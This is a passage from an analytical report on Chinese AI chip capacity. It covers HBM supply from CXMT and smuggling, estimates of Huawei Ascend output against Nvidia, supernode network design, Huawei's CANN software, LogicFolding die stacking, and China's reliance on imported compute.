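Wang and colleagues' figures show CXMT losing more of its output at the wafer stage than in stacking, though they call stacking the major obstacle. Export controls also affect the wafer stage more. CXMT has to make its DRAM without EUV scanners, whereas Epoch AI finds that many of the tools for thinning and bonding dies face few restrictions or none. The controls do cover the machines that fill the holes in the dies with copper, and etchers from Lam Research, but Tokyo Electron can still sell its etchers to China. CXMT may therefore improve its stacking fairly quickly with practice, while raising the yield of its dies could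 take longer.

HBM also uses a lot of wafers. CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, and in 2026 it earned a higher margin on ordinary DRAM.

### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies stockpiled HBM just before the controls took effect. Washington announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They estimate that Samsung directly shipped 11.4 million stacks in total, and that all suppliers together shipped 13 million. Each 910C needs eight 16 GB stacks, so 13 million would have been enough for about 1.6 million chips.

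Epoch AI also uses 13 million in its detailed calculation, but elsewhere it says "more than 10 million", enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Its agreement with Patel and colleagues is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI takes many of its other memory figures from SemiAnalysis.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks some was left for 2026, and works out the amount as follows:

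1. Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. One package in five failed, so this production used up about 7.6 million.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks, after the same losses, are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

The result depends heavily on how many stacks Huawei received. If it received 70 percent of them, it would have enough left for only 150,000 chips, and if it received 90 percent, for about 410,000. If the whole stockpile was 10 million stacks, Huawei would have almost none left.

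### Smuggled memory

Patel and colleagues accused two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, of evading export controls by supplying HBM attached to chips that did not work. Chinese companies could remove the memory and use it with their own processors. By September 2025 the distributors' revenues had returned to normal, which led Patel and colleagues to believe that exposure had stopped this trade.

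Wang and colleagues thought Chinese companies still had other ways to get HBM in June 2026. Some buy through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Others import partly assembled modules that the rules do not treat as finished processors, and recover the HBM from them.

Nobody can count these stacks directly, so Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled memory from the distributors' monthly revenue. It treats all revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It again assumes that Huawei gets 80 percent of the memory. It estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile to make 150,000 extra 910Cs in 2026, and that memory smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs.

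Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and the assumed price is a particular weakness. People familiar with the trade told Reuters that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If the real price were $45, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory. The estimate could also be too low, because the method leaves out smugglers that do not publish monthly accounts.

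### What Chinese memory makers can supply

CXMT is a large and very profitable maker of ordinary DRAM, but it has hardly begun to make HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM. They expect HBM's share to rise to 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

CXMT's latest product is HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT had begun making it in small quantities. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon are testing the memory and plan to use it in products in 2027 if the tests succeed.

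In late October 2026, Reuters' sources said that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT still intended to start limited production within two months because its customers were so short of memory. The Standard also reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive.

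The second potential supplier is XMC, a foundry in Wuhan. Since early 2024 it has been building an HBM line with a planned capacity of 3,000 wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found no confirmation of production. It concluded that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer.

These reports make Epoch AI's forecast that CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, or almost a million stacks, look too high. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip, so HBM3E from wafers started in November cannot be in chips delivered in 2026. The memory would have to be HBM3, and in June Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply that reliably.

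### Adding up Huawei's production in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by working out which memory each chip can use. The old Samsung stacks suit the 910C but are too small and slow for the 950DT, which needs HBM3 or better. The 950PR uses a different kind of memory.

Epoch AI converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and the H100 reaches 1.98, so each 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds and gets 0.79.

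| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left from 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| **All** | | **1,500,000** | **0.59** | **880,000** |

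Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power. Its total computing power is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, and would be 6 percent at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. That is reassuring, but half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a report of Huawei's plans. The split between the other chips is much less certain, though errors there would not change the comparison with Nvidia much. Even if Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, Huawei would still make about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's output.

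Measuring in H100-equivalents also favors Huawei, because it counts peak arithmetic speed and ignores software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software gets less out of each chip than Nvidia's does.

Counting only chips with Chinese HBM leaves the 240,000 950DTs, equivalent to about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output. This separate count is a useful estimate of what Huawei could make if the stockpile and the smuggling both ended, but it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too. Including the 950PR brings the total to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

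### How the 950PR gets around the shortage

Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026, perhaps only 300,000. Epoch AI estimates that total output will instead grow, with all of the growth coming from the 950PR. It expects output of Ascends with HBM to fall from about 800,000 in 2025 to about 750,000 in 2026, which is broadly consistent with the shortage they predicted.

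That growth was possible because the 950PR probably uses something like LPDDR, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Tom's Hardware describes the memory on the first 950PR card as HBM, but that seems unlikely at this volume, because 750,000 cards with 112 GB each would need 84 million GB of HBM. That is more than three times the amount in the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM.

Avoiding HBM reduces a chip's memory bandwidth, which matters little while a model processes a prompt but a great deal while it generates the answer. The 950PR accounts for 43 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate but only about 31 percent of the memory bandwidth.

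Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for running leading language models at scale. Huawei addresses this by leaving text generation to the 950DT. The 950PR therefore only eases the HBM shortage, because a customer who can get many 950PRs and few 950DTs will have a system that processes prompts quickly but still generates answers slowly.

Wafers matter more for the 950PR because HBM supply does not limit its production, which depends instead on SMIC's wafers and yields, packaging and ordinary memory. If Huawei moved much more of its production to such chips, wafer supply could again limit its output, a constraint that Patel and colleagues thought it had overcome.

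Counting chips makes Huawei's growth look faster than it is, because production is shifting towards the 950PR, which has less computing power than the 910C that dominated in 2025. Going by Patel and colleagues' figures for 2025, the number of chips almost doubles in 2026, while their total computing power rises by about half.

### Cambricon and the other makers

Cambricon, whose largest customer is ByteDance, wanted to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output. Up to 300,000 would be its most advanced chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Bloomberg figures in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. SMIC makes these two chips on its N+2 process, and only about 20 percent of the largest dies worked when Bloomberg reported the target.

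Cambricon's accounts suggest it is well short of this pace. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 6 billion yuan, or about $890 million. If it had delivered half of the 500,000 chips by then, it would have earned less than $3,600 per chip, which is very little for a data-centre accelerator. Some planned chips are probably small and cheap, and deliveries may pick up later in the year. But revenue only doubled from the year before, whereas the target required output to triple.

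The other designers are smaller. Moore Threads, for example, earned 1.74 billion yuan in the same half-year. Reliable unit counts for these companies are hard to find, so any national total is rough. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. If so, Chinese designers, including Huawei, would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a little under 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

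Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also compete with Huawei for memory. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 75 percent of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as the other companies increase their own production. How the memory is split hardly affects China's total chip output, but a forecast for Huawei alone will miss some of the growth.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI again counts only Chinese HBM in its forecast for 2028. On that basis, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents that year, compared with nearly a hundred million for Nvidia. Huawei's share would stay at around 1 percent, but for a different reason.

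| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, counting only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is roughly the product of the first two. CXMT and XMC would increase their HBM output faster than Nvidia's suppliers, but Nvidia would get much more computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei could also raise its computing power per gigabyte by giving each chip less memory. It would then need more logic dies from SMIC, and chip output might be limited by wafers instead of memory.

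The 2028 figure for computing power per gigabyte depends on Rubin Ultra, an Nvidia chip whose design is not final. Reports of its memory capacity range from 192 GB to 1 TB, and Epoch AI assumes 256 GB.

Smuggling would have to grow enormously to close the gap. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. The memory alone would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible.

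In a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Other estimates put China's 2030 DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, enough for roughly 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents by the same method. Both estimates of Huawei's output assume that SMIC and the packaging plants can keep up with the memory supply, so they are closer to upper limits than to predictions.

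Forecasts of Chinese memory production have sometimes been too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030, but nine months later Wang and colleagues expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. HBM production has not sped up in the same way. Patel and colleagues had forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, but in October the company was only preparing for limited production of HBM3E.

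CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry with HBM. Its gross margin was almost 85 percent in the first half of 2026, nearly all of it from ordinary memory, and the prospectus for its July share sale did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will still press the company to give more wafers to HBM. If Beijing applies less pressure than they expect, or CXMT's yields stay near 25 percent, Huawei will make fewer chips in 2028 than Epoch AI forecasts, no matter how many wafers SMIC can supply.

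## Whether larger systems, software and stacked chips can make up for weaker ones

Huawei's larger systems already make up for some of its chips' weakness, but they need much more power and floor space and are much more complex. Its software is good enough for Chinese companies to run large models on Ascend chips, but training such models on them has proved much harder. Stacked logic works in a phone, but Huawei doesn't plan to use it in an AI accelerator until about 2030. Nvidia can use all three methods too, so they narrow the gap only where Huawei gains more from them than Nvidia does.

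### From 384 chips to 8,192

Huawei's first big system of this kind, CloudMatrix 384, came out in 2025. It joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks into one scale-up domain, with copper cables inside each rack and optical fibre between racks. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in a single rack with copper alone. CloudMatrix offers up to 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, nearly twice the roughly 160 of a rack of 72 B300s, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

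Huawei had more than 750 Ascend 384 supernodes in commercial use by July 2026, according to *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026). At 384 chips each, 750 systems would contain 288,000 chips. That is a little under half of the 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had made by the end of 2025, so the reported figure is plausible.

In September 2025 Huawei announced two far more ambitious systems: the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, due at the end of 2026, and the Atlas 960, with 15,488, due at the end of 2027, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei unveils new offering for AI infra at Shanghai event* (2025). At full size, the Atlas 950 has 128 processor cabinets and 32 network cabinets and takes up about 1,000 square metres, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*.

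Xu Zhijun claimed that Huawei's system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's upcoming Rubin rack, 15 times the memory and 62 times the network bandwidth, according to Converge Digest. The Rubin rack has 72 chips, so Huawei would need 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power.

Huawei says it has shipped the Atlas 950, but apparently in a much smaller form. The machine it first showed in public, in July 2026, had 16 cabinets and 1,024 chips, although Huawei still gave the maximum as 8,192, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026). On 17 September Huawei said that the system was in large-scale commercial use and that the company had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes of all kinds, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). Three days later China Review News Agency, drawing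 on a report by the state agency Xinhua, gave the maximum as 1,024 chips for the 950 generation and 4,096 for the 960.

No public report describes a working installation of 8,192 chips. Huawei may yet build one, but if 4,096 is the limit for the next generation, the company has cut the planned size of that system by almost three quarters. A system of 4,096 Ascend 960DTs would have about 8 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, no more than Huawei originally promised for the Atlas 950.

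| System | Chips | Link speed per chip, each way | Network | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | full speed between all chips | over 750 in use (Huawei) |
| Atlas 950, as exhibited | 1,024 | 1 TB/s | layered | in commercial use (Huawei) |
| Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 1 TB/s | layered | no known installation |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | full speed between all chips | shipping |
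| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | full speed between all chips | due in the second half of 2026 |

### Why a full-speed network is hard to enlarge

Connecting every pair of chips with its own cable would take 2,556 cables for 72 chips and more than 33.5 million for 8,192, so engineers use switches instead. In Nvidia's rack, every chip connects to one layer of switches that can carry the traffic of all 72 chips at once without slowing any of them. Engineers call this a non-blocking network.

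If a network switch has 64 ports, one layer of switches can join 64 chips. Joining more requires a second layer, and each first-layer switch must use half its ports to connect to it. Two layers can join 2,048 chips at full speed. A network of 8,192 chips needs a third layer. It uses five switch ports for every link that leaves a chip, compared with one in a single-layer network, and most of the extra links are long enough to need optical modules at both ends.

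Huawei paid for a non-blocking network in CloudMatrix 384, but Epoch AI finds that the company can't do the same at 8,192 chips and instead builds the network in levels. Sixty-four chips share a cabinet, 16 cabinets form a pod of 1,024, and a further layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through shared links, where it may have to queue.

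The exhibited machine has 16 cabinets, exactly the size of one pod, so it does not test the top layer, where congestion is likely to be worst.

Huawei's figure of 1 TB/s is the speed at which each chip can send data into the network, but the data may arrive more slowly. A better measure would be bisection bandwidth, the total rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. Huawei hasn't published this figure, which would have to be about 4,100 TB/s for 8,192 chips to communicate at full speed.

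The comparison doesn't entirely favour Nvidia. Once data leaves an NVL72 rack, the speed drops to 0.1 TB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed inside it. An Ascend 950 that reached only a fifth of its rated speed across the whole system would still be faster. Google also uses a network in which speed depends on position, joining up to 9,216 of its own AI chips in one domain. The design is therefore reasonable, but it leaves more work to the software.

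### Which work suits a large domain

Programmers can split a model between chips in several ways, and some need far more communication than others. If they divide the arithmetic of every layer, the chips must exchange partial results several times per layer and wait for one another. This method works best among a few chips with very fast links, and Nvidia's software keeps such work inside the rack where possible.

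A large domain is better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which most leading Chinese laboratories now build. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. If a model has 256 experts, each chip holds 32 of them in an eight-chip domain but only one in a 256-chip domain. Each chip in the larger domain therefore has fewer parameters to store and repeatedly read from memory, which suits the weaker Ascend chips well.

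The drawback is that the chips must exchange a huge number of messages. But Huawei says 96 percent of these are only two bytes long, so the time to send and receive a message matters more than the link's bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks this kind of work could let Huawei use much of the combined computing power of its pods, if the software keeps most of the traffic local.

Many everyday uses don't need such a system. If a model fits on eight chips, a company can serve more customers by running more copies, which don't need to exchange data with each other.

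### Power, space and breakdowns

聯合新聞網's *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC 384超節點已商用超750套* (2026) names energy use and floor space as the main drawbacks of Huawei's approach. The chips alone account for much of the energy. A B300 draws about 1,400 W and the first Ascend 950 card about 600 W. Based on peak figures, the B300 does nearly three times as much 4-bit arithmetic per watt as the Ascend card, and about twice as much 8-bit. At 600 W each, 8,192 Ascend chips would draw 4.9 MW, excluding the network and cooling. About 1,800 B300s would match their 8-bit speed on 2.5 MW.

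China can handle the higher power use better than most countries because it has plenty of electricity, but it is less able to spare the chips. A system with 8,192 chips uses up scarce memory, and it needs extra switches and optical modules that also have to be made or bought.

Systems with more parts break down more often. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs stopped 419 times in 54 days (cited in 陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*), or about once for every 2,100 days of work by a single GPU. At the same rate, a 72-chip rack would stop about once a month and an 8,192-chip system about four times a day.

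Meta attributed more than half of the unexpected stops to faulty GPUs and their memory, and fewer than a tenth to network switches and cables. 陶 is therefore mostly wrong to blame Meta's design, which linked ordinary servers through a slower network, and to present the supernode as the remedy. A supernode has just as many processors that can fail, and tighter links between them can spread a failure further. Huawei says its optical network is 100 times more reliable, but even a perfect network would not prevent most of these stops.

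Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its first 72-chip Blackwell racks, but it plans to link 576 chips in a single system in the Rubin Ultra generation, now expected in 2028, and perhaps 1,152 in the generation after that. Huawei's systems are larger for now, but that advantage will matter less as Nvidia links more racks, because each Nvidia chip does several times as much work as one of Huawei's.

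### CANN and CUDA

An AI model needs a lot of software to run on a chip. This software turns each mathematical step into instructions for the chip, controls what stays in fast memory, and, where possible, moves data while the chip is doing other work. Nvidia's version, CUDA, dates from 2007. Huawei first released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA.

Good software can improve performance as much as several generations of hardware. Epoch AI cites tests of one Nvidia rack with two programs for serving a model. At the same response speed for each user, one program produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second on each GPU and the other produced 9,228, a nearly fivefold difference that doesn't appear in the chip's specifications.

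Nvidia's CUDA software improved largely because demanding customers kept finding its faults. When a laboratory training a new kind of model finds that an operation runs slowly, Nvidia's engineers fix the problem, and the next chip may include a circuit for that operation. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei. These laboratories are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to get more out of each chip. They also publish more about their models than most American laboratories do, which helps Huawei see earlier what its next chip will have to run.

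Huawei has tried to speed this up by making CANN open source in 2025, so that outside programmers can fix or change it themselves. By July 2026 the project had about 12.4 million lines of published code and 3,500 active developers a month, according to 凤凰网科技. That is a respectable start, but small beside Nvidia's millions of registered developers. CANN also supports PyTorch, vLLM and Triton, widely used tools that let programmers write most of their code without thinking about the brand of chip.

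Huawei's systems also need good software more than Nvidia's do, but Huawei's software is less mature. A programmer can place work on any of the 72 chips in an NVL72 and expect the same speed, whereas a bad placement on a layered network of 1,024 or more chips can leave thousands of circuits idle until data arrives.

### Training on Ascend, and running models on it

Training is the hardest task for such a system, because one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. Small numerical errors can also build up until the model stops learning. Running a finished model is less demanding, because a company can spread requests over many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working.

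The best-known attempt by an outside laboratory to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips was DeepSeek's work on R2. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run, according to Epoch AI, and went back to Nvidia chips. The Financial Times, which reported the story in August 2025, said DeepSeek still meant to use Ascend chips to run the model.

Huawei has had more success with its own models. In 2025 its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips, and then a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000. They estimated that the second run did useful work at 30 percent of the chips' theoretical peak, a decent result for a model of that type. These reports are good evidence that Ascend can train a large model. They are poor evidence that a customer could do it unaided, because Huawei's researchers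 can easily consult the engineers who made the chip.

In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory, released an image generator called GLM-Image and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend hardware with Huawei's software. This comes closer to an outside test, but Zhipu worked closely with Huawei, and training an image generator is a smaller job than training a leading language model. Huawei also advertises CloudMatrix 384 as the only Chinese supernode to have trained a state-of-the-art model, but the reports of that claim don't name the model.

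The public evidence on DeepSeek's V4 generation is about running the models. STAR Market Daily, a Shanghai financial newspaper, reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek had said the price of its Pro version should fall sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes ship in quantity. This implies that DeepSeek expects to serve customers on those machines. The remark doesn't reveal which chips trained V4, so it doesn't prove that DeepSeek has stopped using Nvidia chips.

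R2 failed on older chips and software, so its failure does not show that newer ones will fail too. The 950DT, the version of the new chip intended for training, should provide better evidence in 2027. It would settle the question if a laboratory other than Huawei trained a large language model entirely on Ascend chips and published the number of chips, the length of the run and the interruptions.

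### How LogicFolding joins two dies

He Tingbo's third answer is to build upwards. HBM makers join their dies with solder bumps, but these are too large and too far apart for signals that have to cross between two halves of a processor in a fraction of a nanosecond. Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper:

1. The factory finishes each wafer with a layer of tiny copper pads set in glass.
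2. It polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, with the copper very slightly below the glass.
3. A machine turns one wafer over, lines up the pads and presses the surfaces together, and the glass sticks.
4. Heat makes the copper expand, so that the facing pads meet and fuse.

The connection pads in the Kirin 9050 Pro, Huawei's first folded chip, have a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, according to a Huawei paper described in Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. That pitch allows about 444,000 connections per square millimetre, or some 54 million on a 121 mm² die, which is consistent with Huawei's claim of about 50 million. Only 10 to 15 percent of them carry signals. AMD's first stacked processors, which put extra cache memory on top of a complete chip, had a pitch of 9 micrometres, which allows one thirty-sixth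 as many connections per square millimetre.

Ahmad and Wagner say that with connections this dense, the bond works almost like another layer of wiring. Huawei says its critical paths, the slowest routes that limit the clock speed, are up to 70 percent shorter. Shorter wires also use less power because they need fewer repeaters, the small amplifiers that keep a signal strong over a distance.

Laboratory cross-sections and die photographs of the chip, which went on sale in September, also show which parts of the design Huawei folded across two dies. Bùi stresses that each major block spans both dies, with most of a core's logic on the upper die and its caches directly beneath the units that read from them. This integrates logic and cache more closely than AMD's design does. But Huawei has mostly stacked logic on memory and has hardly begun to stack logic on logic. That choice is sensible because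 cache runs cool and the lower die's older process is good enough for it.

Ian Cutress, a chip analyst, called Huawei's scaling law "a repackaging of what the industry has always done." He has a point about the theory, since every chip designer tries to shorten wires. The pitch would be a real advance if independent measurements confirmed it. Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm will license Huawei patents, some related to LogicFolding, but neither company has named the patents, and the deal also covers 5G and much else.

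### Huawei's claimed gains

Huawei has published two sets of figures for the folded chip, and they look inconsistent at first.

| | Keynote and papers of 2026 | ISSCC 2027 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² of footprint | up 54% | up 59% (32% more transistors on 17% less area) |
| Clock speed | up 13% at peak, fast core | up 10–29% at the same voltage |
| Power | down 41% (fast core), 58% (graphics), 66% (AI unit) at equal performance | down 15% in typical use |

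The ISSCC figures come from a summary Pravda.ru published before the February presentation, and the 59 percent is calculated from them. The two sets of figures agree fairly well on density and speed but differ widely on power. In the 2026 papers, Huawei slowed the new chip to the old one's speed, which allows a lower voltage and makes the power result look better. People don't usually run a new phone at the old one's speed, so 15 percent is probably closer to what an owner would notice.

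Part of the power saving also comes from using more silicon. The AI unit does the same work as before at a 63 percent lower clock speed, but it takes up two and a half times the area. Two and a half times the circuits running at 37 percent of the speed would do 93 percent of the original work, so size alone could explain almost all of the drop in clock speed. A flat chip with an AI unit that big could have saved much of the same power, but folding helped Huawei fit the unit into a phone.

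### Why density per footprint misleads

Foundries measure transistor density in a single layer, while Huawei divides the number of transistors in the whole stack by the area the stack covers. By that method, the Kirin 9050 Pro has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro.

But the two dies together contain about 70 percent more silicon than the old chip. The figure of 238 million counts both layers, so each layer averages 119 million, nearly a quarter less than before. One likely reason is that the lower die is made with an older process. Another is that the roughly 80,000 vertical channels that carry power and signals through it take up about 8 percent of its usable area. The gain comes from using more silicon per phone, which is a drawback for a company short of advanced wafers.

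Huawei's goal for 2031 is 400 million transistors per square millimetre, which it calls equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner convert this target to the scale they use for foundries and get 295 million. Huawei's method counts stacking, so a fair comparison has to count it for other companies too. Ahmad and Wagner apply that method to AMD's MI450X, an accelerator with one die on a 2 nm process and another on a 3 nm process, and get 460 million in 2026.

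The goal is also a big jump from the 292 million Huawei expects in 2030, which is close to the limit for two layers at its present density. To reach 400 million a year later, Huawei would need a third layer, a much finer process or, as Ahmad and Wagner suggest, some use of EUV.

### From phones to the Ascend 990

Phone chips are easier to stack than large AI chips because smaller dies are less likely to have defects. At the defect rate that Epoch AI assumes for SMIC, about half of all two-die stacks would have two good dies if the dies were the size of a Kirin phone chip, compared with about 12 percent for dies the size of those in the Ascend 950 and about 1 percent for 800 mm² dies. Huawei could improve these yields by testing dies before bonding them or by switching off faulty cores, but a bad bond can still ruin good dies.

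Heat is the other reason, because an Ascend runs far hotter than a phone chip. Most of an accelerator's die is arithmetic circuitry, so Huawei couldn't put all of it above a cooler layer of cache without giving up much of the gain in density. Making tens of millions of phones a year also provides plenty of practice at bonding, though the process may still be difficult. Huawei uses the folded chip only in its most expensive models, which IT之家 takes as a sign that too few finished packages work, and Bernstein says yield and heat are still unsolved problems.

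Accelerators have more to gain from stacking than phones do. A die's connections to memory and to other chips run along its edges. If engineers double its width and height, they get four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge, so the need for data grows faster than the connections that supply it. Memory bonded to the face of the die could connect across the whole surface. For this, Huawei would need a new kind of stacked memory from Chinese suppliers that can't yet make ordinary HBM in volume.

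Huawei plans to use LogicFolding first in the Ascend 990, around 2030. The four generations before it won't have stacked logic. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly also stack dies, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. If both of Feynman's layers use that process, Epoch AI estimates that it will have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for the unstacked Ascend of the same year. Feynman's design isn't final, and its lower layer may well use an older process, as in AMD's stacked chips, which would make its advantage smaller but still large.

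Huawei can buy most of the machines it needs to stack chips, because the loose rules on bonding tools help it as much as they help CXMT. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of bonders for single dies, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. But a stack of three or more layers needs many more copper-filled channels than a stack of two, and the machines that fill them are restricted, so the controls will hinder Huawei more when it tries to meet its 2031 target.

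## How far Chinese AI depends on imported chips

Chinese AI still depends heavily on foreign chips, although Chinese data centres now buy mostly domestic ones. Nvidia and AMD chips probably provided at least half of the computing power installed in China at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rent large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad, and they seem to have trained most of their leading models on Nvidia hardware.

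### Four ways to measure dependence

Chinese chipmakers look strongest in new purchases. They supplied 41 percent of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025 and Nvidia 55 percent, according to the market research firm IDC, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. In August 2026 TrendForce (2026) expected Chinese chips to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end market that year.

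IDC counts chips regardless of their computing power. An H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, has about a fifth of the computing power of Huawei's 910C. Nvidia's 55 percent share also implies that it sold about 2.2 million chips in one year, more than all the H20s it is thought to have sold, so IDC probably included smaller graphics cards. Measured by computing power, Chinese companies' share of official sales in 2025 was therefore probably higher than 41 percent.

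The stock of installed chips changes more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* totals the chips China had acquired through every route by about the end of 2025.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
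| **All** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

On these figures, foreign companies' chips provided half of the computing power inside China. With rented chips included, the foreign share is 68 percent.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents. Adding the roughly 400,000 that Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes to official Nvidia sales would put the foreign share inside China at about 57 percent. Epoch AI is very unsure of the smuggling figure, and its full range gives a foreign share of 46 to 71 percent.

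A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This match is only limited support for the figure, because the second method depends on what share of China's chips are in use at any moment. That share could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, and each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000.

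Many Chinese-designed chips also contain foreign parts. Huawei's 910B and 910C provide 78 percent of the Chinese-designed computing power in ChinaTalk's table. They use foreign memory, and many have dies made by TSMC. Other Chinese designers account for only 11 percent of the computing power inside China, and some of them also used imported memory. Dependence on foreign parts should fall in 2026, because half of the Ascend chips Huawei expects to make are 950PRs, whose dies and memory are probably Chinese.

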